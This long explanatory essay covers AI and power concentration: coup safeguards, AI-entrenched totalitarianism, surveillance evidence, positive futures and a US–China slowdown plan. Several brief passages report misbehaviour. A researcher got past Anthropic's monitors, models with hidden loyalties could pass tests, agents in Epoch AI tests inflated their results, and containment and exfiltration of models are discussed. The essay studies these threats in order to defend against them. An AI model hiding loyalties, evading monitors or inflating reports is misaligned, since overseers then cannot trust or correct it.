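| Tests before the military uses a model | The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model | A model with a hidden loyalty might behave well in tests |
| Powerful hacking AI for defenders first | In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to protect software | The company largely decided who got access |
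| Outside checks on AI companies | METR has examined internal data at Anthropic, and six firms have promised audits | Both are voluntary, and Anthropic redacted much of the METR evidence |

Even a model that nearly always refuses needs other safeguards. Suppose it refuses 99% of requests to help with a coup, and a plotter privately tries 100 wordings. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. By contrast, a general who asked 100 officers for help would probably be caught long before reaching the last one. Forethought therefore wants companies to log how people use powerful AI, review the logs, and have the AI alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup.

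Whoever runs a company or a country may be able to switch such protections off. A senior executive could have far more access than the METR researcher who got past Anthropic's monitors. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so safeguards can help even if a determined leader could remove them. Removing them would also alert others if several people had to approve the change. Putting different people in control of training, security and audits is therefore more valuable than another written promise from the person in charge.

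Merging AI development into one national project would ease the race between companies and might make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But it would leave the government and the military dependent on one supplier, with no equally capable rival to check its AI for hidden loyalties. Forethought opposes such a merger unless other risks require it. If a government went ahead anyway, Forethought would want the legislature and the courts to oversee the project, several organisations to have access to its AI, and no single official to control it.

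## What could make totalitarian rule permanent

A group that seized power with AI would still have to keep it, and the most brutal regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years. The Soviet Union became far less murderous after Stalin died in 1953, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that such regimes could have lasted much longer, and that future technology may remove the weaknesses that ended them.

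An authoritarian government mainly wants people to obey, while a totalitarian one also tries to change how they think and live through an official ideology, police terror, propaganda and control of the economy. There have been too few totalitarian regimes for useful statistics, so the figures below cover autocracies of every kind.

### Why past regimes ended

Caplan considers succession the greatest weakness of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and neither left a lasting successor who shared his goals. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinists publish. Later leaders stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes", but by 1985 few reliable veterans of the Stalin years were left, and the party chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who began moderate reforms and lost control of them. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were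 starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good, so Caplan rejects the common view that these systems collapsed because they had become unworkable.

AI could remove the need for a successor, either by speeding up medicine enough to stop rulers from ageing or by continuing to enforce a ruler's wishes after death. However, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, because most lose power in some other way first. This is consistent with Caplan's argument, which concerns rulers whom nobody at home could overthrow and for whom death was the main limit left.

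A regime can also survive the loss of its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) found in *New Data Set* that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the same group stayed in control.

Splits within the elite are more dangerous. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, studied more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and found that they most often ended through coups or through changes guided by the incumbents. Insiders bring about both, so a dictator may gain more from replacing officers and officials with loyal AI than from watching the public more closely. Caplan likewise expects better surveillance of the public to add little, because the real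 threat is hidden sceptics inside the party, whom he imagined regimes might one day find with brain scans or genetic tests. AI officials could be much easier to screen. The Soviet leadership couldn't put Gorbachev through thousands of simulated crises before appointing him, but a regime could do this with an AI.

Popular revolts can depend on insiders too. Tunisia's dictator, Zine Ben Ali, fled in 2011 after weeks of protests, and former supporters among the military and civilian elites then helped move the country towards democracy. Armed robots that obeyed only the ruler would not change sides, and surveillance might prevent a protest from forming.

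Foreign rivals can threaten a totalitarian regime by invading, as the Allies did Nazi Germany, or by showing its people a better way to live. Communist officials who saw the outside world knew that people there were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can isolate itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that other countries can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be most stable if one regime ruled the whole world, or if every country were totalitarian, as in George Orwell's *1984*. A world regime could stagnate without a rival overtaking it.

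AI might give one state a decisive advantage over the rest. Caplan doubted this in 2008 because he thought modern communications would stop any country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long enough. Events so far support his view, since several companies in two countries have built advanced AI, but an intelligence explosion could change that. AI might also make it easier for a country to stay isolated, because a closed country whose AI did its research could keep up with its rivals without sending scientists or officials abroad.

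Finally, a regime's beliefs can drift. In "*The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* Book Club Commentary, Part 6," on Econlib, Caplan suggests that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, while a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. An AI enforcer would not have to hand over to a new generation, because the regime could keep using copies of the first one.

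### How AI could preserve a regime's goals

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The institution would have to store its goals, keep its AI faithful to them and defend itself.

Written rules are a poor way to store goals, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored AI could answer questions about cases the regime's founders never considered, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if such copies become possible. To protect the stored mind from errors, the regime could keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct each piece of data to match the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check. The majority is then wrong with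 a probability of 0.03% for three copies, 0.001% for five and less than one in a billion for eleven. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies have to be far enough apart that one earthquake can't destroy them all.

An AI that learns about the world may change its values, even if the regime has stored the original perfectly. For important decisions, the regime could restart several unaltered copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and let them debate and vote. It could also regularly reset the AI systems that do routine work. Voting cancels out random changes, but it doesn't help if new knowledge pushes every copy in the same direction. The regime might then forbid the thinking that causes such changes, which could mean ending philosophy. In the extreme case, it could stop all technological and social progress so that its AI never faced a situation the founders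 had not foreseen.

A regime with no military or economic equal could defend itself by spreading backups around the planet. It could also use AI to watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space. Finnveden and colleagues think the main remaining limits would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

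They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI would stay faithful. They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They discuss whether this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They also assume that most economic and military power already supports the institution, so their argument doesn't show that anyone could gain that much support. They do suggest one reason rulers might seek such stability. If AI made technology and politics change very quickly, rulers would need much more stability just to stay in power for their own lifetimes, and extending it further might then take little extra effort.

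### How small the yearly risk has to be

If a regime has the same chance p of ending each year, its chance of lasting t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. Its median life is the time at which this chance reaches one half:

| Yearly chance of ending | Median life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 10 years | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
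| 2.7% | 25 years | 6% | About 1 in a trillion |
| 0.07% | 1,000 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with 4,587 country-years of data. If those were all years of autocratic rule, at most 6% of regimes ended each year, and probably somewhat fewer because some were still in power in 2010. The rate also depends on what counts as a new regime. For the same countries and years, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes where Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocracies and democracies, so regimes end about twice as often under Djuve and colleagues' definition.

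Dictatorships have become more durable. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since, according to figures by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright in the blog Democracy Digest. If "typical" means the median, the yearly risk of a regime ending fell from 6.7% to about 2.7%. Digital tools spread over the same period, but that alone doesn't prove they caused the change. The risk would have to fall another 40-fold to give a regime an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, and 40,000-fold to give it an even chance of lasting a million.

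To last a thousand years, a totalitarian regime would have to remove nearly all the threats to its survival at once. Suppose succession, elite splits, revolt, foreign rivals and ideological drift each bring a 1% chance of collapse a year. A regime that completely removed four of them would still have a median life of only 69 years. AI is worrying because it could affect all of these threats.

A regime wouldn't have to be that stable from the start, though. Finnveden and colleagues point out that it could become more stable over time. If its yearly risk of ending began at 5%, the same as an ordinary dictatorship's, and halved every decade, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting indefinitely. But if the risk stopped falling at 0.5% a year, the regime would probably end within another 140 years.

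### What AI surveillance does now

The most detailed evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. They found that when unrest in a prefecture (a district below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, police and other security agencies increased their purchases from facial-recognition companies by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Something else might have caused both increases, so they repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from the weather and from whether protests were happening elsewhere that day. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

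They used the weather again to test whether the technology worked. Weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect in prefectures whose security agencies had one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI. The reduction was about half for the same increase in AI and high-resolution cameras combined. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made a clear difference. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. The state therefore needed fewer street officers who might refuse an order.

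The purchases also helped the AI industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest had produced 48.6% more software two years later, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. This weakens the old hope that a repressive state must fall behind in technology, at least in technology that is also useful for repression.

The evidence that AI reduced unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. Prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so those that bought more may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the basic estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. To last a thousand years, a regime would also have to eliminate nearly all risk, and a quarter less unrest in bad weather is far short of that.

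More recent work is more sceptical. According to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in dissent despite increasing surveillance. Both findings can be true, since there might have been even more protests without AI. In Iran, the government used AI-equipped street cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. Millions of people then protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) attributes the regime's survival to extreme violence, with a death toll that may have exceeded 30,000, rather than to technology. The regime still depended on having enough people willing to shoot, and armed robots would remove that dependence.

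Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that AI can't reliably find unknown dissidents. Suppose ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99% accurate. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police can either ignore the alerts or pursue everyone flagged and turn innocent people against the state. Anastasopoulos and Lian say no amount of computing power can change this, which seems too strong. A second, independent check that was also 99% accurate would reduce the number of innocent people flagged to about 100, and AI could make such checks cheap. But the two checks might make the same mistakes, and people learn to avoid behaviour that gets them flagged. The argument also has less force against rulers who, like Stalin, don't mind punishing innocent people.

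AI may make a larger difference in countries that are only now becoming autocratic. Carrozza and colleagues note that China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police before it added AI, while other governments can now buy surveillance as a package. Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, including more than $470 million by Nigeria, according to a study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). Language models may lower the cost further. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that they make widely available abilities that states already use for surveillance, such as sorting texts and mapping social networks. Russia's Oculus system, for example, detects banned material online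 and monitors the people who share it.

### What could still bring such a regime down

Rulers who frighten everyone often don't know what is going on. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect AI to have the same problem, because frightened citizens hide their opinions and local officials manipulate the figures. During a banking scandal in Henan in 2022, for instance, officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red, which would have looked like an outbreak to anyone who trusted the data.

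An AI official might report whatever earned it a good score, even without a family to protect or a prison to fear. Agents in Epoch AI's research tests inflated their results although nobody had threatened them. Even so, bad information would matter less to a world regime than it did to Stalin, because no other state would be left to invade it.

The regime's AI could also fail to stay loyal. Current training often produces behaviour that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations, and a ruler who wants to lock in a regime needs AI that stays loyal in situations nobody has imagined. If millions of copies of one model run the police and the army, a single flaw or hidden loyalty could turn them all against the ruler at once. People might then be rid of the dictator but still not be free. Finnveden and colleagues warn that if alignment remains unsolved while AI grows more powerful, the likely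 alternative is rule by misaligned AI, which could be just as permanent.

Rival states are probably the best protection against permanent totalitarian rule. Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one is left. The 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks the risk depends on whether people can compare their country with others. He admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and they predate modern AI.

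A regime also has to specify what it wants to preserve. An instruction to obey the party is useless if two factions each claim to be the party. Storing a founder's mind would help only until a copy that had learned about later events disagreed with the original, and someone had to decide which one to obey. This is a serious obstacle for a regime that wants to spread its ideology to new planets and new kinds of minds, but a much smaller one for rulers who just want nothing to change, since AI can fairly easily recognise and forbid anything new.

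### Should good institutions be permanent?

The same methods could protect democracy or human rights. One argument for using them this way is that AI might make dictatorship impossible to escape. If democracies always had even a small yearly chance of becoming dictatorships, permanent dictatorship would then be nearly certain over a long enough time. To avoid that, people would have to keep dictatorships reversible or make democracy extremely stable.

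Some constitutions already protect parts of themselves from amendment. Germany's forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. The United States Constitution originally barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. This protected a practice that nearly everyone now considers a crime, but the protection was temporary and relied on people to enforce it. People today may be just as wrong about something, and an AI that enforced their values forever would keep anyone from correcting the mistake.

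Finnveden and colleagues therefore see more promise in institutions that resist all changes except those from sources people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would protect the process by which people correct their mistakes without deciding its conclusions in advance. But the institutions would still have to define terms such as "person", because a rule of one person, one vote would mean little if digital minds could vote and a rich candidate could make a billion copies of a supporter.

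Enforcement is an even harder problem. An AI powerful enough to stop every future dictator would also be the most valuable thing a dictator could capture. A narrower rule that nobody may make themselves impossible to remove from power needs less agreement about values than a permanent list of rights, and several independent bodies could each enforce it. They would still need enough power to stop a would-be dictator, but not so much that one of them could take over.

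## What the good outcomes look like

If people avoid extinction, stagnation and dictatorship, they still have to choose what to do with the future. People who have described a good future disagree about what would produce abundance, who should make the important decisions, how the gains should be shared, and how people would spend their time.

### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the best-known vision of a good outcome, Dario Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for weeks. Millions of copies run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and expects it to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

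He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks smarter researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also come later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue them in parallel.

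Amodei doesn't think intelligence can solve everything quickly. Cells take time to grow, good data may not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits are slow to change. Some experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so he doubts AI could deliver a century of progress in one year.

Some of his forecasts go beyond the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and thinks that a reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150, much as life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Another doubling would require slowing ageing, and nobody could confirm within ten years that a treatment lets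 people live to 150.

Clinical trials are another obstacle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. At that speed, a drug that entered the process three years after powerful AI arrived would reach patients in year 10 or 11. Drugs that work very well need smaller trials, and regulators approved the first Covid vaccines in nine months. But he warns that a surge of new drugs could overwhelm the system, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept. His compressed century therefore depends on regulatory changes as well as better AI.

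### What AI has already delivered

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence that more intelligence can greatly speed up research. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in 1992–2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. AI also did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

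This supports Amodei's view that extra intelligence can be enormously valuable when little else holds research back. But mathematicians don't have to grow cells, recruit patients or build factories, so their field is a poor guide to how fast AI could advance medicine.

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*), Gommers and colleagues (2026) report that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. AI did not increase false alarms, and in interim results it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

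These results are good, but they don't show that AI saved lives. If the two groups were the same size, AI helped find about 29% more cancers at screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. That is about seven extra cancers found at screening for every one fewer between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been dangerous tumours caught early, but others may have grown too slowly ever to harm the patient. Finding out how many deaths earlier detection prevented would take much longer.

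AI has also improved hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind's model predicts storms three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry found that by early September the model's forecasts of storm paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by up to 30% at five days. An extra day's warning helps people who can leave, but people who have no car, have nowhere to stay or distrust the authorities may still not evacuate.

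In both cases AI improved a service that already existed. Sweden already had clinics, scanners and a national screening programme, and the software would have no scans to read in a country without them. Neither result shows that AI can quickly develop a new drug, manufacture it for billions of people or make it affordable. Amodei said in August 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*).

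### Who would get the benefits?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is less confident that AI will reduce poverty than that it will cure diseases, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence. He hopes about half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's current level in 5 to 10 years. Starting from the $2,000 per person he quotes, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's income per person is around $13,000, so catching up would take at least ten years, and longer if the population grew.

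Amodei's 2024 essay offers little more than guesses about how people in rich countries would live if their work lost its value. By 2026 he was more worried and more specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calculates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, which would be $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, and Amodei expects AI to create fortunes of several trillion dollars. He supports progressive taxes, and in his policy essay he adds long-term income support and investment accounts for everyone. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

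Amodei agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that democracy may stop working once the economy no longer depends on ordinary people. Taxes could make people comfortable without restoring their influence. Gifts from founders have the same weakness, because the founders decide who receives them.

Amodei doesn't think AI naturally favours democracy either. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support its strategy. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant. A government outside the coalition might see this offer as an ultimatum, since its people would get the new medicines only if it accepted rules written by others. Inside the coalition, a few companies would hold much of the power. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said he is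 "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in the industry.

### Could simpler or more widely shared AI be enough?

Two scenarios from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, describe ways to reach abundance without concentrating so much power. In the first, called Tool AI, people build powerful systems that assist them but have little ability to act on their own, so people continue to make the decisions. A model that predicts the shape of proteins, for example, doesn't need to run a laboratory or pursue its own goals. If the tools also need people to operate them, workers keep some of their bargaining power, and some of the gains can still reach them through wages.

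The mammography and hurricane results show that such tools can be very useful. But it would be difficult to stop developers from going on to build agents, because a company that sells an agent able to finish a whole project will usually beat one whose product needs a skilled operator. Tool AI would therefore probably need rules that every major developer had to follow.

The other scenario is d/acc, which stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, many communities and companies develop technology, giving priority to whatever helps people defend themselves or cooperate, such as secure software, vaccines and better ways to make group decisions. Broad access to the technology spreads the gains, and no single government or company controls it. Communities can then choose different ways of life.

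This works only if defence is easier than attack. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that attackers may have a strong advantage in biology, where one group can release a disease that everyone else has to contain. Ma reports that Amodei also doubts that giving models away would spread power much, because those with the most chips could still do the most with them. That is a good reason not to rely on open models alone, but a hospital or a small country that runs its own model depends less on a foreign company than one that can only rent access.

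### What would people do all day?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom assumes that humanity has solved its technical and political problems, so he largely sets aside who decides and how people share the gains. He asks what would make life worth living afterwards. If machines only replaced jobs, people could still exercise to stay healthy, study to understand the world and bring up their own children. With more advanced technology, a pill could keep them fit, a device could give them knowledge directly and a robot might raise their children better than they could. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, because people could get nearly anything they wanted without effort.

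He thinks a good life would still be possible. People could feel great pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use a club to get a ball into a hole instead of carrying it there. Some purposes would still require a particular person. For example, someone who had promised to write a poem for a friend could not keep the promise by having a machine write a better one.

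Amodei is similarly unworried about whether people will find meaning, and thinks the economic problem is harder. He enjoys video games, swimming and seeing friends, none of which earns him money, and he doesn't mind that other people are better at cycling up mountains. Chess supports his point, since people still devote their lives to it decades after computers overtook them. But today's chess players live in a society that needs most people for something. It is less clear how people would feel if nobody needed anyone's work, and no experiment has come close to testing this.

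*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that some goods remain scarce however rich society becomes. Only one person can win a race, and only a few can live in the best house on the coast. People who care mainly about their rank might keep fighting over it despite the abundance.

Even helpful AI could undermine the good life it makes possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that people might be "puppeted" by systems that watch everything they do and tell them what to do and say next. They might do well by following this advice, but they would have little freedom and nothing to be proud of. This might count as a utopia if lives were judged only by how pleasant they felt.

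### Why survival might not be enough

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter as much as making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value it could. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, where 1 is the best we could realistically hope for. Making survival certain would raise this to 0.10, while tripling the value of the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 0.24. Increasing that value from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

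The result depends heavily on the two starting figures:

| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from making surviving futures ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The lower figure has more room for improvement. MacAskill's views are close to the first row. Someone as pessimistic about extinction as MIRI is closer to the last row, and should worry about survival at least as much as about the value of the future, even if they accept MacAskill's estimate of that value.

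The table also leaves out how hard each improvement would be. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his argument, because nobody knows how to make the distant future three times as good. He claims only that the two goals have roughly similar priority. Some work serves both, such as preventing a small group from seizing power.

A future with a value of only 10% could still be wonderful. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse say a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, with little animal suffering, and argue that even this might fall far short of the best. Someone who would choose that world over a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction values it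 at more than 60%, and so has much less reason to accept MacAskill's conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that taking such a gamble could be wrong even if it had the higher expected value.

### Are the best futures hard to reach?

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single serious mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They note that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other terrible wrongs, often without recognising them as wrong. Today, people keep tens of billions of animals in miserable conditions. A rich future society could make a comparable mistake, for example by mistreating digital minds that can suffer.

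In one model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and only one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Fewer than 2% reach half that value.

The result comes largely from multiplying the factors. If value were their average, the best one in a thousand futures would reach about 0.87, and 69% of futures would be at least half as good as that. Multiplying makes sense for some flaws. For example, if most of the population were digital minds in constant pain, beautiful art would hardly make up for it. But multiplying makes less sense for other flaws, since a happy and free society that lacked variety would still be worth a lot.

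The model also assumes that success in one area doesn't make success in another more likely. But a society careful enough to treat digital minds well would probably handle other moral questions carefully too, which would make very good futures more common. On the other hand, the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, such as one filled with suffering. It shows how the best futures could be hard to reach, but doesn't establish that they are.

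### One person's utopia is another's dystopia

The best future is also hard to reach if people disagree about what it is. Someone who thinks adding happy lives always makes the world better would regard a civilisation that stayed on Earth as a tragic waste, because a galaxy could support vastly more people. An environmentalist might want humanity to leave other planets alone. Someone who cares only about how life feels might fill the future with minds in permanent bliss, while a person who values friendship, knowledge and achievement would see almost nothing worthwhile in that future.

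Political ideals conflict as well. One proposal in *Mapping Positive Visions* is for AI to work out what people would want if they had thought long enough, and then make it happen. People who think nobody should impose values on others would consider this domination, however wise the AI. Another proposal is for humanity to accept a limited share of the universe in a deal with its AI successors. Some people would be grateful for a secure home, while others would see the deal as surrender. Even Amodei's hope that people will gain full control over their weight, appearance and reproduction would horrify some religious conservatives.

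### Could people agree or trade?

A small target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of aircraft. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet planes are common because engineers design them to fly. People with superintelligent advisers might similarly discover and correct their moral mistakes. They would also be so rich that helping others would cost them little.

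Moorhouse and MacAskill think these arguments have some force, but less than optimists hope. Two people with different values could take perfect advice and still disagree, and many people might not want advice that challenges their beliefs. Greater wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. *Better Futures* estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would be $800 billion a year, but they give away only about $50 billion. Moral progress may not continue by itself. Many oppressed groups won rights by protesting and striking, which chickens can't do, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

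Trade requires less agreement. Suppose one group wants to protect nature on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds. If each supports the other's plan, both can get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes this kind of bargain, combined with partial moral agreement, as the most likely way to reach a very good future.

A bargain is much harder to reach if one group hates what the other wants, for example if one wants to settle space and the other opposes it on environmental grounds. People could also make threats, such as to create suffering unless they get what they want. Those with nothing to offer might get nothing, so if a few companies or governments controlled most resources before the bargaining began, trade could satisfy them perfectly and still leave everyone else out.

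MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In *Better Futures*, he suggests aiming for "viatopia" rather than a final utopia. Viatopia is a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. Such a society could keep improving without first agreeing on a final goal and avoid making today's mistakes permanent.

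Another way to live with disagreement is to let people choose among different societies and leave any they dislike. But people can only leave if they have somewhere to go and their rulers can't stop them. *Mapping Positive Visions* points out that some authority would have to protect the right to leave against everyone, including powerful AI, and that nobody could opt out of that authority. It also notes that most positive visions skip the dangerous period before they begin, when AI is advancing quickly and nobody has settled who will control it.

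## Agreements to slow down, and the dangers they carry

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described one way to get through the dangerous years that would come before any good outcome. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it.

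### Plan A step by step

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, in China or in places where one of the two has great influence.
2. They track down existing chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5%.
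3. They move these chips into licensed data centres, which each side's inspectors can enter. Monitoring equipment, which would take a year or two to develop, shows both governments what the chips are doing.
4. From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a ceiling on capability. The governments raise it together, and people everywhere can use the models.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause near the level of the best human experts and set millions or even billions of such AIs to work on alignment and other problems.
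6. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AI is aligned, they give it final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. People continue to make everyday policy.

During the pause, safety depends mainly on containment. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do, and guards search people for storage devices. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. At 100 kilobits a second, a ten-terabyte model would take about 25 years. But a data centre that serves millions of customers has to send out data much faster than that, so this protection suits research sites better than commercial ones. Alexander accepts that none of these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops short of building one.

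Alexander thinks China might agree to a slowdown because it shares many of America's fears and is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms that attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspectors can check whether each side keeps its promises, but they can't settle who should be ahead. Plan A would struggle to win Washington's agreement, while Amodei's version of a slowdown, which keeps the American lead, would struggle to win Beijing's.

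### Can inspectors find enough chips?

Events in late 2026 give some reason to doubt sales records. In early December, members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, over allegations that the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. He said he had not known of any diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Investigators could still find large data centres from their electricity use, so smuggling is unlikely to change the estimate of 98.5% much.

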